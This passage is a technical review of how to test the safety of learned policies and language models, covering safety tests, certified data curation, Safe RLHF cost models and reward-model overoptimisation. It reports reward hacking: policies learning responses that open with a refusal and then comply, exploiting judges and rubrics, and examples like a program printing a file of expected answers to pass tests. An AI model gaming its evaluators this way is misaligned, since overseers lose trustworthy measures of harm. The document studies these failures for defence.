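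"No Solution Found" is an acceptable answer only if there is something to fall back on, such as the hospital's current dosing rule. An algorithm that always gave this answer would satisfy the definition, so designers also need to know how often an algorithm returns a usable solution. In one of Thomas and colleagues' examples, a linear model had to make similar average errors for two groups of people. The version using Hoeffding's bound needed about 500,000 training examples before it returned a solution more often than not. The version using a t bound needed about 1,500, and its observed failure rate stayed below the permitted 5 per cent. Testing a new policy on an old log also requires reweighting the data, which neither version had to do.

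Thomas and colleagues changed the design in two ways for their insulin experiment. First, they assumed that the user supplies a few candidates in advance, so they tested all of them on the full log and divided δ among them instead of splitting the data. Second, they weighted each logged day by a single ratio instead of a product of ratios, however many decisions the day involved. They could do this because their system draws a dosing policy at random and follows it for a day, and each candidate is a new set of probabilities for that draw.

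They ran 200 trials with a detailed simulator of a patient with type 1 diabetes. Their algorithm never returned a change that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. A similar algorithm without the test often did make it more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. Two hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent. The constraint also required only that a new treatment be no worse than the current one, which helps only if the current one is acceptable.

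### Using held-out data to enforce the constraint

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) also divide their data in two but use both parts during training. In each round, the software fits a classifier to the training set, using the current multipliers as penalty weights, then checks the constraints on the validation set and adjusts the multipliers. The classifier may have millions of parameters, but the validation data can affect them only through a few multipliers. This makes it much harder for the classifier to satisfy the constraints only on the data it has seen.

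The validation set can't then serve as the final test. A constraint's multiplier rises as long as the classifier violates that constraint on the validation set, which pushes the classifier to satisfy it there. Satisfying it there is therefore weak evidence about new data, just as a cost critic's estimate that matches the budget is weak evidence after training. A confidence bound for a single classifier chosen in advance no longer applies either. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that their approach reduces overfitting to the constraints but does not eliminate it.

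A wider bound can still be valid. In one version of the method, the multipliers can take only a fixed list of values, and the training set alone determines the classifier for each value. The margin then has to cover only the classifiers for those values. However, the simplified algorithms used in the experiments have no guarantee. It is simpler to hold out a third dataset until training is over.

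For a robot or a dosing rule, each of these sets would consist of logged runs, and every check would need off-policy evaluation. Splitting the runs three ways would leave even fewer for the final test, which already needs many.

### Certifying the training set

Another approach is to use the labelled data to check what a policy will learn from. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, do this for cases where nobody can write down a reliable cost function but a person can still recognise unsafe behaviour. Their procedure has five steps:

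1. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one. The software uses these comparisons to learn a safety score for every state.
2. The software averages the score over each logged run and ranks the runs.
3. It draws 200 runs at random, and the labeller marks each one as over or within budget.
4. It tests whether the safest-looking 15 per cent of runs are clean enough. If they are, it tests a larger share, and so on up to 70 per cent, stopping at the first failure. The last share that passed becomes the training set.
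5. It trains a policy to imitate the runs in that set.

"Clean enough" means that at most a quarter of the selected runs are over budget. The procedure has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection that fails this standard. About 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall in the top 15 per cent, and that share passes only if at most about four of them are over budget. If no share passes, the software reports this and trains on a smaller, cautious selection without a certificate.

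Haroon and Fleming tested the procedure on fifteen simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. The policies' average cost was within budget on twelve tasks, but the training set was certified on only four. Imitating only the runs that were truly within budget, which requires a label for every run, also succeeded on twelve.

The certificate covers the data, so it does not bound the policy's cost. On Swimmer, a task where a simulated body must swim without exceeding a speed limit, one selection was uncertified but well within the standard, with only 14.5 per cent of its runs over budget. The policy trained on it still had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. A policy trained on a larger selection from the same ranking had an average cost of 14.6, so the more cautious selection had probably removed data that the policy needed. Even a policy that imitated only within-budget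 Swimmer runs had a cost of about 37.

The result also depends on the learning method. Haroon and Fleming trained CDT, which learns to act according to a target cost, on their certified selections. On the four certified tasks, all 36 training runs produced policies within budget. These tasks included two navigation tasks where CDT had exceeded the budget when trained on the full data. On another task, CarRun, a policy trained by simple imitation of the certified set had a cost of 0.65 against a budget of 10, but CDT exceeded the budget in one of three training runs.

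The 10 per cent guarantee limits how often the procedure issues a wrong certificate, counting the times it issues none, but not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. Haroon and Fleming measured both by repeating the random draw of 200 runs thousands of times. On the HalfCheetah task, the procedure issued a certificate in 24 per cent of draws, and a fifth of those certificates were wrong. On Ant, it issued one in fewer than 1 per cent of draws, and every certificate was wrong. The guarantee still held, because wrong certificates occurred in at most 7.8 per cent of draws in any setting.

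In an appendix, they ran each finished policy for 2,000 new episodes and calculated an empirical Bernstein bound on its average cost at 90 per cent confidence. All five policies passed on ten of the fifteen tasks. The table shows some of the results, with the average over the five policies and the bound for the worst of them.

| Task | Budget | Average cost | Upper bound | Training set certified | All five policies pass |
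| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 2.3 | 12.2 | Yes | Yes |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 18.5 | 24.0 | No | Yes |
| CarButton2 | 25 | 18.4 | 26.1 | No | No |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 21.0 | 65.8 | No | No |
| Swimmer | 20 | 59.7 | 221.3 | No | No |

On PointCircle1, three policies had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two had costs of 27.6 and 59.1. Haroon and Fleming checked whether the size or cleanliness of the training selection could have predicted these failures. Each measure explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost across policies. They conclude that a policy of this kind "can only be caught by running it".

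They nevertheless regard the test of the executed policy as a complement to the data certificate. The certificate is available before anyone trains or runs a policy, and it remains useful for other policies trained on the same data. These are reasonable grounds for checking the data first, but not for skipping the test of the policy. On PointGoal2, the policies passed the test even though their training data had no certificate.

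The 200 judgements could also serve as an independent measure if they came from people who had watched the runs. In the experiments, however, both the comparisons and the labels came from the simulator's cost function, so the results don't show how well the method works with human judges. The method still worked when Haroon and Fleming added random labelling errors to the comparisons.

### Limiting how far the new policy departs from a safe one

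The difficulties with importance weighting grow with the distance between the two policies, so another option is to limit that distance. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reference policy that is known to be safe and an untested optimised policy. It caps the ratio of any action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe one at β. A very low β keeps the new policy almost the same as the safe one, and raising β moves it towards the optimised policy.

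The cap also limits the importance weights. In the setting of Prinster and colleagues, each round has one context and one action, such as a medical question and an answer, so a weight is a single ratio. For a robot, the ratios would still multiply over a run, but the weight would grow more slowly. If no ratio exceeded 1.2, the largest possible weight after ten crossings would be about 6, compared with 9.8 million in the earlier example.

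The remaining problem is how to choose β from a limited number of records. Prinster and colleagues start with the safe policy and raise the cap gradually. They accept a cap only if its estimated risk, adjusted upward for the small sample, is within the limit, and the same is true of every more cautious cap they evaluated. They point out that estimating the risk at every possible cap and taking the highest that appears safe would favour caps whose risk happens to be underestimated. The records used for this calibration are separate from those used to optimise the policy.

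In use, the system draws possible actions and rejects some so that the accepted actions follow the capped policy. The user can therefore change the risk limit without retraining, though this takes extra computing time. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, moderate risk limits improved the results because the system evaluated fewer designs that could not work.

The method controls only the average loss and provides no way to establish that the reference policy is safe. A hospital could rely on years of experience with its current dosing rule, but a new kind of robot may have no such history.

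### The assumptions behind each guarantee

Coverage means that the log contains every kind of action the new policy might take. If the old policy always took the detour, importance weighting has no data on the shortcut to reweight, and a fitted critic can only extrapolate from other actions. Many deployed systems always choose the same action in the same state, so their logs may not cover any other policy. An operator who expects to test new policies later should add some safe random variation while collecting the log.

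Importance weighting also requires the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. Software can record these as it runs, but for human drivers and doctors they have to be estimated, and the errors multiply over the steps of a run. If the old policy took the shortcut 10 per cent of the time and the analyst assumes 12 per cent, the weight of a run with ten shortcuts will be too small by a factor of about six. Fitted Q evaluation and COptiDICE don't need these probabilities.

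| Method | What it estimates or guarantees | Coverage | Logging probabilities | Unchanged conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety test with importance weighting (Thomas and colleagues) | The new policy's expected cost or harm | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Fitted Q evaluation (Le and colleagues) | The new policy's expected cost | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Conformal policy control (Prinster and colleagues) | The capped policy's average loss | The cap excludes actions that the safe policy never takes | Needed | Needed |
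| Certified safety curation (Haroon and Fleming) | The share of over-budget runs in the training set | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Fresh episodes of the finished policy | The policy's expected cost | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Certified safety curation needs the fewest assumptions because its guarantee covers a fixed collection of runs. It requires only that the 200 labelled runs be a random sample and that their labels be correct. Any claim about a policy trained on that collection would need further assumptions.

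An operator can't easily verify from a log that conditions haven't changed. A different mix of patients can make old records misleading, and the operator can look for such changes by comparing recent records with older ones. But that comparison can't reveal changes that the new policy will cause, such as forklift drivers taking advantage of a more cautious robot, because the log contains only the drivers' reactions to the old policy.

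## Language models: new prompts scored by the same cost model

Testing a language model on new cases is easier than testing a robot or a dosing rule, because the model can answer ten thousand new prompts in an afternoon and nobody is harmed if the developer keeps the answers private. But no sensor records how harmful an answer is, so a person or a program has to score it. In constrained training, the scores usually come from a second neural network, the cost model. If the developer also uses that network to score the new answers, the measurement is not independent, even though the prompts were held out from training.

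### From human comparisons to a cost model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned it into a constrained problem. The language model is the policy, the prompt is its starting state, and the response is the sequence of actions it takes. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Annotators label each response as safe or harmful. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to self-harm.
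2. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, ranking them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.
3. The software fits a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings and labels. Each gives a response a single number.
4. The software trains the language model to raise its average reward score while keeping its average cost score at or below zero.

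The cost model, written C, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. The probability that people judge response y more harmful than response y′ is

σ(C(y) − C(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88 per cent, and so do scores of 103 and 101. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only the difference between scores matters, so comparisons alone can't determine which score separates safe responses from harmful ones. Dai and colleagues therefore add the labels from step 1 to the training objective, which pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

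Each of the three rounds used a newly trained cost model. On test data, these models matched the annotators' judgements of which of two responses was more harmful about 75 per cent of the time, and of whether a response was safe 85 to 96 per cent of the time.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the labels don't keep zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Because k responses give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, it argues, the comparisons can push a safe response above zero merely because the others are safer. However, the objective in Dai and colleagues' paper includes two label terms for every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. Pandit and colleagues' examples of errors are more persuasive. In one, Safe RLHF's cost model rated as unsafe a reply telling a novelist that nobody can realistically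 pick a lock without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith.

Dai and colleagues first required every response to score at most zero. They replaced this with the weaker constraint in step 4, which limits only the average score, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response. Averaging is more permissive here than it was for the warehouse robot, whose costs were never negative, because negative scores can offset positive ones. If 40 per cent of responses score +5 and the rest score −5, the average is −1 and the constraint holds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a later method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. This addresses the offsetting but not errors in the scores themselves.

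### Cost model and cost critic

Safe RLHF uses both a cost model and a cost critic. The cost model scores a finished response, and training treats that score as the actual cost. The critic estimates the score while the response is still incomplete.

Fresh samples reveal errors in the critic but not in the cost model, because the cost model's scores are the standard for comparison. The cost model has the same role as the warehouse's incomplete floor map.

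Suppose the cost model gives −3 to any response that opens with a refusal, even if the forbidden instructions follow. Training will favour such responses, since they are also helpful. On ten thousand new prompts, the policy will produce more of them, and the cost model will again give each one −3.

The method in the next example uses a cost model without a critic. It trains the policy by comparing the cost model's scores for two finished responses to each prompt, so there is no critic that could underestimate the cost. But the policy still moves towards responses with low scores, including those whose scores are mistakenly low.

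### A safety test on held-out prompts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) added a safety test to Safe RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian design of training on one part of the data and testing on the other.

During training, the policy has to satisfy a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average score + K × standard deviation of the scores ≤ τ,

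where τ is the threshold, zero or lower. K is the sum of two terms, each like the margin of a t bound. One depends on the number of responses in a training step and is multiplied by 4. The other depends on the number of test prompts and is multiplied by 2. The enlargement allows for the many policies that training tries out, some of which will look safe by luck.

If a training step uses 128 responses and the test uses 4,000 prompts, K is about 0.5 at an accepted error rate of 10 per cent. With a standard deviation of 5 and a threshold of zero, the training target is an average of −2.5.

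The finished policy then answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the software releases the policy only if a t bound on the average score is at most τ. Otherwise the developer can go back to the base model. With the same figures, the margin in this test is only 0.1, so a policy that reached its training target would pass easily. (The printed pseudocode compares the bound on the raw score with zero. This is correct only when τ is zero.)

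### The quantity in the theorem

Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ, the accepted error rate. Their theorem defines safety through

g(π) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's response and C is the learned cost model. A policy is unsafe if g is above zero.

The algorithm can release an unsafe policy only if g is above zero while the calculated upper bound on g is at or below zero. The bound is then lower than g, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid. Besides the usual conditions for a t bound, validity requires that the test scores have the right expected value. They have it by definition, because g is the average of those same scores minus the threshold.

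That step would fail if g stood for harm as people judge it. Let H(x, y) be the score that careful human judges would give on the same scale. Then

E[H] = E[C] + E[H − C].

The safety test bounds the first term on the right but doesn't measure the second. Suppose the average score is −1.0, the upper bound is −0.9, and the cost model scores this policy's responses 2 units too low on average. The average by human judgement is then +1.0. Testing ten times as many prompts would lower the bound to about −0.97, but the average by human judgement would still be +1.0.

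The second term also depends on the policy. It could be close to zero on the cost model's training data and large on the finished policy's responses, because policy training favoured responses that the cost model scores too low.

The threshold is hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons from *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset of human judgements, but left out the label terms that Dai and colleagues use to place zero. Without those terms, adding 5 to every score would leave the predicted comparisons unchanged, but a policy with an average score of −3 would move to +2 and fail. The shift can also differ from prompt to prompt, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading such a model's raw scores as absolute values. A small penalty on large scores would determine the shift, but it would put zero near the average training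 response instead of at the border between safe and harmful.

The theorem still rules out one kind of error, which is concluding from a lucky sample that the average score is within the threshold. Chittepu and colleagues also state that it assumes deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

### The judge behind each result

| Experiment with HC-RLHF | Source of the scores | Result |
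| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 trials, Qwen2-1.5B, δ = 0.1, τ = 0 | The training cost model | No unsafe policy |
| One trial at each of five thresholds, Llama3.2-3B | The training cost model | HC-RLHF within all five; Safe RLHF over at −9 and −12 |
| Harmlessness comparison with Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts, Llama3.2-3B | GPT-4o mini | 46% wins, 25% ties, 29% losses |

For each of the 30 trials, Chittepu and colleagues drew a new training set of 1,000 prompts from a larger pool. They evaluated every returned policy on a large held-out dataset. Thirty trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent, which is just enough to support the promised limit of 10 per cent.

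Every candidate passed the safety test and was within the threshold on the larger dataset, so the trials included no unsafe policy for the test to reject. The trials are evidence that pessimistic training works as intended, at least at a threshold of zero, but they don't show how the test performs when training goes wrong.

Of the five thresholds tested, Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, where a method without a margin would be expected to have difficulty. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial per threshold is too few to estimate a failure rate.

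In both experiments, "unsafe" means that the cost model's average score was above the threshold. If the cost model scored some kinds of harmful responses too low, it would do the same on the held-out dataset, and the count of failures would still be zero.

The third experiment uses a different judge, which the paper calls GPT-4 but an appendix identifies as GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. The judge played no part in training, so a policy that had merely learned to exploit the cost model would have no particular advantage with it. Its preference for HC-RLHF, by 46 wins to 29 losses, is therefore modest evidence that the improvement is real. If the two policies were equally harmless, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. The result was similar with another base model, Qwen2.5-3B, at 49 wins and 33 losses.

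A win rate compares two policies, so it can't show whether either one is within an absolute limit. The win rate could be the same whether both policies are harmful on 1 per cent of prompts or both on 60 per cent. If both refuse a request, the judge may still record a win for the more courteous refusal. Testing an absolute limit requires rating each response on its own. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), reviewers did this by scoring each response from 0 for unsafe to 3 for safe, without knowing which model had written it.

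### Separate judges on the trained policy's own responses

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) report the most informative check of a training judge in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to avoid harmful responses, using Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They used no budget or multiplier, but the judge served as a cost model because its output defined harm during training.

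Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the policies' responses for measurement only. For harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues counted the responses that a separate judge labelled harmful but Jev passed with at least 93 per cent confidence. They compared the first 50 training steps with the second half of training.

When the reward was Jev's probability, this passed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all eleven runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run it fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent of responses. Harm that Jev could detect fell faster, so in most runs passed harm made up a growing share of the remaining harm.

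The outcome was different when the reward was 1 if Jev's probability was below one half and 0 otherwise. Passed harm rose from 2.41 to 3.93 per cent in one Llama run and from 2.00 to 3.74 per cent in the other. This rise did not show up on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, where the original model complied with 29 per cent of requests and the trained policies with 16 and 17 per cent.

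In another pair of runs, an open safety classifier called WildGuard replaced Jev. Passed harm barely changed when measured with Qwen3Guard, but when measured with gpt-oss it rose in both runs, doubling in one from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent. Most of the responses behind that increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Of 310 such late responses, Qwen3Guard labelled 18 unsafe. A single separate judge would have caught the problem only if the developer had happened to choose the right one.

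Separately trained judges can miss the same harmful responses. In a test on human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 harmful ones. Another classifier, Llama Guard 3, confidently passed 15 of those 30. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would have passed about three.

Lee and colleagues also had two people label 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs. Ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to the final human label. GPT-4o mini flagged none of the ten, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, flagged the same single response.

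The human labels also showed errors by the separate judges in the other direction. Of 60 responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, people called only 13 per cent harmful, so most of Jev's apparent misses were false alarms by Qwen3Guard. That figure is uncertain because the two annotators often disagreed. It rises to 33 per cent if a response counts as harmful when either annotator called it harmful. No response that Jev had confidently passed was harmful according to both. These may well be borderline cases that no instrument could classify clearly.

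*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller check of GPT-4o mini, the judge in the HC-RLHF comparison. Two of the paper's authors labelled 200 responses from models with and without safety training, without knowing which model had produced each response or how the judge had labelled it. The judge agreed with them on 93 per cent. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had labelled a harmful response safe, so its estimate of the harm rate on this sample was six percentage points too low.

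Neither check gives one finished policy's overall harm rate with a confidence bound. Lee and colleagues chose most of their 200 responses from groups where errors seemed likely, and the 200 responses in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* came from many models. Dai and colleagues came closer in 2023. Their annotators labelled responses to evaluation prompts, and the share marked harmful fell from 53.08 per cent for the original model to 2.45 per cent after three rounds of Safe RLHF. Those labels didn't depend on the cost model, but they came from the workforce whose judgements had trained it, so any kind of harm that these annotators tended to overlook would be missing from both the labels and the cost model.

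### A check with human labels

The safety test needs only a few changes to measure harm as people judge it. Suppose a developer wants at most 5 per cent of responses to be harmful and accepts a 5 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a policy.

1. The developer writes down what counts as harmful, the limit, the number of labels and a rule for settling disagreements between labellers.
2. The developer freezes the language model together with its standing instructions, its filters and the settings that control randomness in its responses.
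3. The software draws new prompts at random from the expected use, and the model answers each one once.
4. The software picks 400 of the responses at random, without regard to their cost scores.
5. At least two people label each response independently. They see only the prompt and the response.
6. The developer applies the disagreement rule, counts the harmful responses and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound.

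The policy passes if at most 12 of the 400 responses are harmful. If Dai and colleagues had measured their 2.45 per cent on 400 responses, the upper bound would have been about 4.2 per cent, and their final model would have passed.

The limit in step 1 is a rate instead of an average score, so its meaning doesn't depend on where a cost model puts zero, and very safe responses can't offset harmful ones. The rule for labeller disagreement has to come first because it can decide the result, as the gap between 13 and 33 per cent in Lee and colleagues' audit shows. The cautious rule counts a response as harmful if any labeller says so.

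The random subset that people check in step 4 must include responses that every automatic judge rates as safe. Checking only the responses that the cost model flags would take less work and would correct false alarms, but it would never find the harm that the cost model misses, which the check is meant to find.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a labelling procedure that could be used for step 5. Three people each labelled the same 150 responses from models at different stages of training, without seeing the model, the training step or the automatic judge's score. But the three were also authors of the paper, and outside labellers would have less stake in the result. The labellers should also not be the people whose comparisons trained the cost model. Some harms, such as a wrong drug dose, need a specialist to recognise them.

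Human labels are expensive, and an automatic judge can make them go further. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) studies tests of this kind, which decide whether a model's rate of unsafe responses is within a threshold although the judge makes mistakes. One approach it considers, prediction-powered inference, estimates the harm rate as

the judge's rate on all responses + the average of (human label − judge's label) on the human-labelled subset,

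with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. Suppose the judge flags 2 per cent of 20,000 responses. People label a random 1,000 of them and find 12 harmful ones that the judge missed and 2 false alarms. The estimate is 2 + 1 = 3 per cent, with an upper bound of about 3.6 per cent. The 1,000 human labels alone would give about 4 per cent. The gain is larger when the judge agrees with people more often, and a poor judge widens the bound without biasing the estimate.

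If the policy fails, the labelled responses are useful for training a better cost model. Dai and colleagues did this between rounds, collecting new labels on the latest model's responses and retraining the cost model on them. Testing the retrained policy then requires new prompts and new labels.

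## Evaluators that the trained system can exploit

A cost critic that underestimates cost and a cost model that omits some kinds of harm are both cases of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse under such use. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes several mechanisms behind the law. Three of them call for different remedies: selecting for favourable noise, moving into cases the evaluator was not trained on, and behaviour aimed at the scoring process itself.

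### Three causes and their remedies

Picking the option with the best noisy estimate makes the estimate look better than the truth, as with the cost critic. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of an apparent improvement is real when the errors are independent and normally distributed:

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors).

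Suppose the true costs of the warehouse robot's candidate policies and the errors in their estimates both have a standard deviation of 5. The share is then 25/50, so a policy that appears to be 10 units below the average is about 5 below. If the errors had a standard deviation of 10, it would be only 2 below. A lower estimate still points to a lower true cost, so this kind of noise wastes effort but doesn't make the policy worse. Errors that are occasionally extreme can do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring options.

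Training can also take the policy into cases unlike any the evaluator learned from. If a reward model was trained only on fairly short answers, and the longer ones were better, it may give higher scores to longer answers without limit. A policy trained against it will then write far too much, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen in practice. These errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

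Finally, the policy's actions may affect the scoring. A robot that nudges a pallet in front of the overhead camera will have no recorded violations, and a program that finds the file of expected answers and prints them will pass its tests. Restricting access prevents this by stopping the system from reading the tests or changing what they record.

| Cause | New data, same scoring | New instrument | Restricted access |
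| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable noise | Helps if the new data bring new noise | Helps if its errors are independent | No effect |
| Cases the evaluator never saw | Helps a critic, if the sensors record costs correctly | Helps if it is accurate in those cases | No effect |
| Behaviour aimed at the scoring | No reliable help | Helps unless the same behaviour affects it | Prevents it for as long as the barrier holds |

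A learned judge with fixed weights repeats its errors on new prompts, whereas the noise in an operator's direct count of the robot's costs changes with each run.

### Training against one model and scoring with another

To see how far a score has drifted from what it should measure, researchers need a second score that training does not use. Human judgements would be the natural choice, but fitting a curve takes a great many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of the humans:

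1. The large "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of responses and marked the better one. The researchers treated its scores as the truth.
2. Smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices.
3. The researchers optimised a language model's responses against one proxy at a time.
4. They scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model, and plotted the scores against the distance from the starting model.

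They measured distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. In the formulas below, d is the square root of this divergence.

They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. These curves fitted the gain in gold score:

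best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β describes how strongly the curve bends downwards. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing among 6 responses gives a gain of about 0.75, and choosing among 150 gives the maximum of 1. The gain falls back to 0.75 with 22,000 responses and to zero with 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then found that it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000.

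Under their formula for noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, so noise alone cannot explain why it fell. They attribute most of the fall to cases outside the proxy's training data, which fits their finding that β was smaller for larger proxies. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same when the language model had 6 billion parameters as when it had 1.2 billion, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

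The distance at which the peak occurs also depends on the data behind the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier research for often taking the proxy as given, without asking how much optimisation its preference data could support. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot locate the peak. In constrained training, the equivalent would be a cost model whose scores keep falling after the actual harm has begun to rise. A safety test that used the same cost model, as HC-RLHF's does, would then pass the later, more harmful policies by a wider margin than the earlier ones.

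### Ensembles of reward models

Comparing several reward models might reveal errors that any one of them makes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with sets of five. The researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each, using different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Their scores differed much more on responses from a policy trained to score well on one of them, especially when their pretraining differed.

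Ensembles of reward models improved best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task. A bigger evaluator rated the summaries chosen by a single large reward model above the starting model's in 85.3 per cent of comparisons. This rose to 87.3 per cent with five reward models that had the same pretraining, and to 90 per cent with five that had different pretraining.

However, the ensembles still rewarded some output patterns that all their members scored highly. In training for helpfulness, lists grew to about 50 per cent of answers, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

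Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy to regions where every member of an ensemble makes the same extrapolation error. The members' agreement then looks like certainty. CAL's ensemble of cost critics has the same weakness.

### Four grades of independence

A developer can score a finished policy on new data using the same judge, a new judge trained on the same labels, new labels, or direct measurement of the harm. Each option is more independent than the one before it.

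**The same judge on new data.** Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems. The reward came from another language model, which saw each solution but not the correct answer. Wang then tested the policies on 200 new problems. For one pairing of policy and judge, the judge accepted 68 per cent of the answers before training and 100 per cent after 150 steps, while the proportion of correct answers fell from 33 to 9 per cent. When training instead rewarded the same policy for correct answers, it finished at 32 per cent correct, so the judge's errors probably caused the fall. The judge's acceptance rate on the new problems did not reveal the fall, because the same judge had provided the reward in training.

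At the threshold Wang used, this judge initially accepted 80 per cent of correct answers and 45 per cent of wrong ones. Late in training it accepted 99 per cent of wrong answers, so it could accept correct answers at a rate at most one percentage point higher. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such scoring systems, explains that the difference between these two rates sets the strength of the training signal.

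A judge with 7 billion parameters did better. Its acceptance rate for the same policy rose only from 47 to 58 per cent, and accuracy stayed at 33 per cent. Across twelve pairings, judges that were better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones at the start were exploited less by the end. The study used small models and few training runs, and Wang could not separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of its advantage over the policy.

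Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with PaLM 2 and with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the models that had supplied the reward. PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data, revealed more cases in which further training made the responses worse. The researchers conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can overstate performance.

Shared criteria cause a similar problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A training judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Three stronger models from different companies checked the answers against the same rubric. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited points that all three stronger models rejected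 rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not grow.

Those stronger models could detect the training judge's mistakes, but not the rubric's omissions. With the rubric, they chose the answers of the medical policy trained with the better judge over the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the same three models chose the original's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight was for including things, and little was for avoiding errors. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact figures could change with another run. Still, the reversal suggests that replacing the judge may not be enough if the rubric stays the same.

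**New labels** from people or models that had no part in producing the training labels remove the shared data and criteria, but not necessarily shared weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the proxy–gold design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and smaller language models as training judges. When the training judges gave a score straight away, the familiar pattern appeared, with the training judge's scores rising and the gold judge's eventually falling. Using larger training judges delayed this pattern but did not prevent it.

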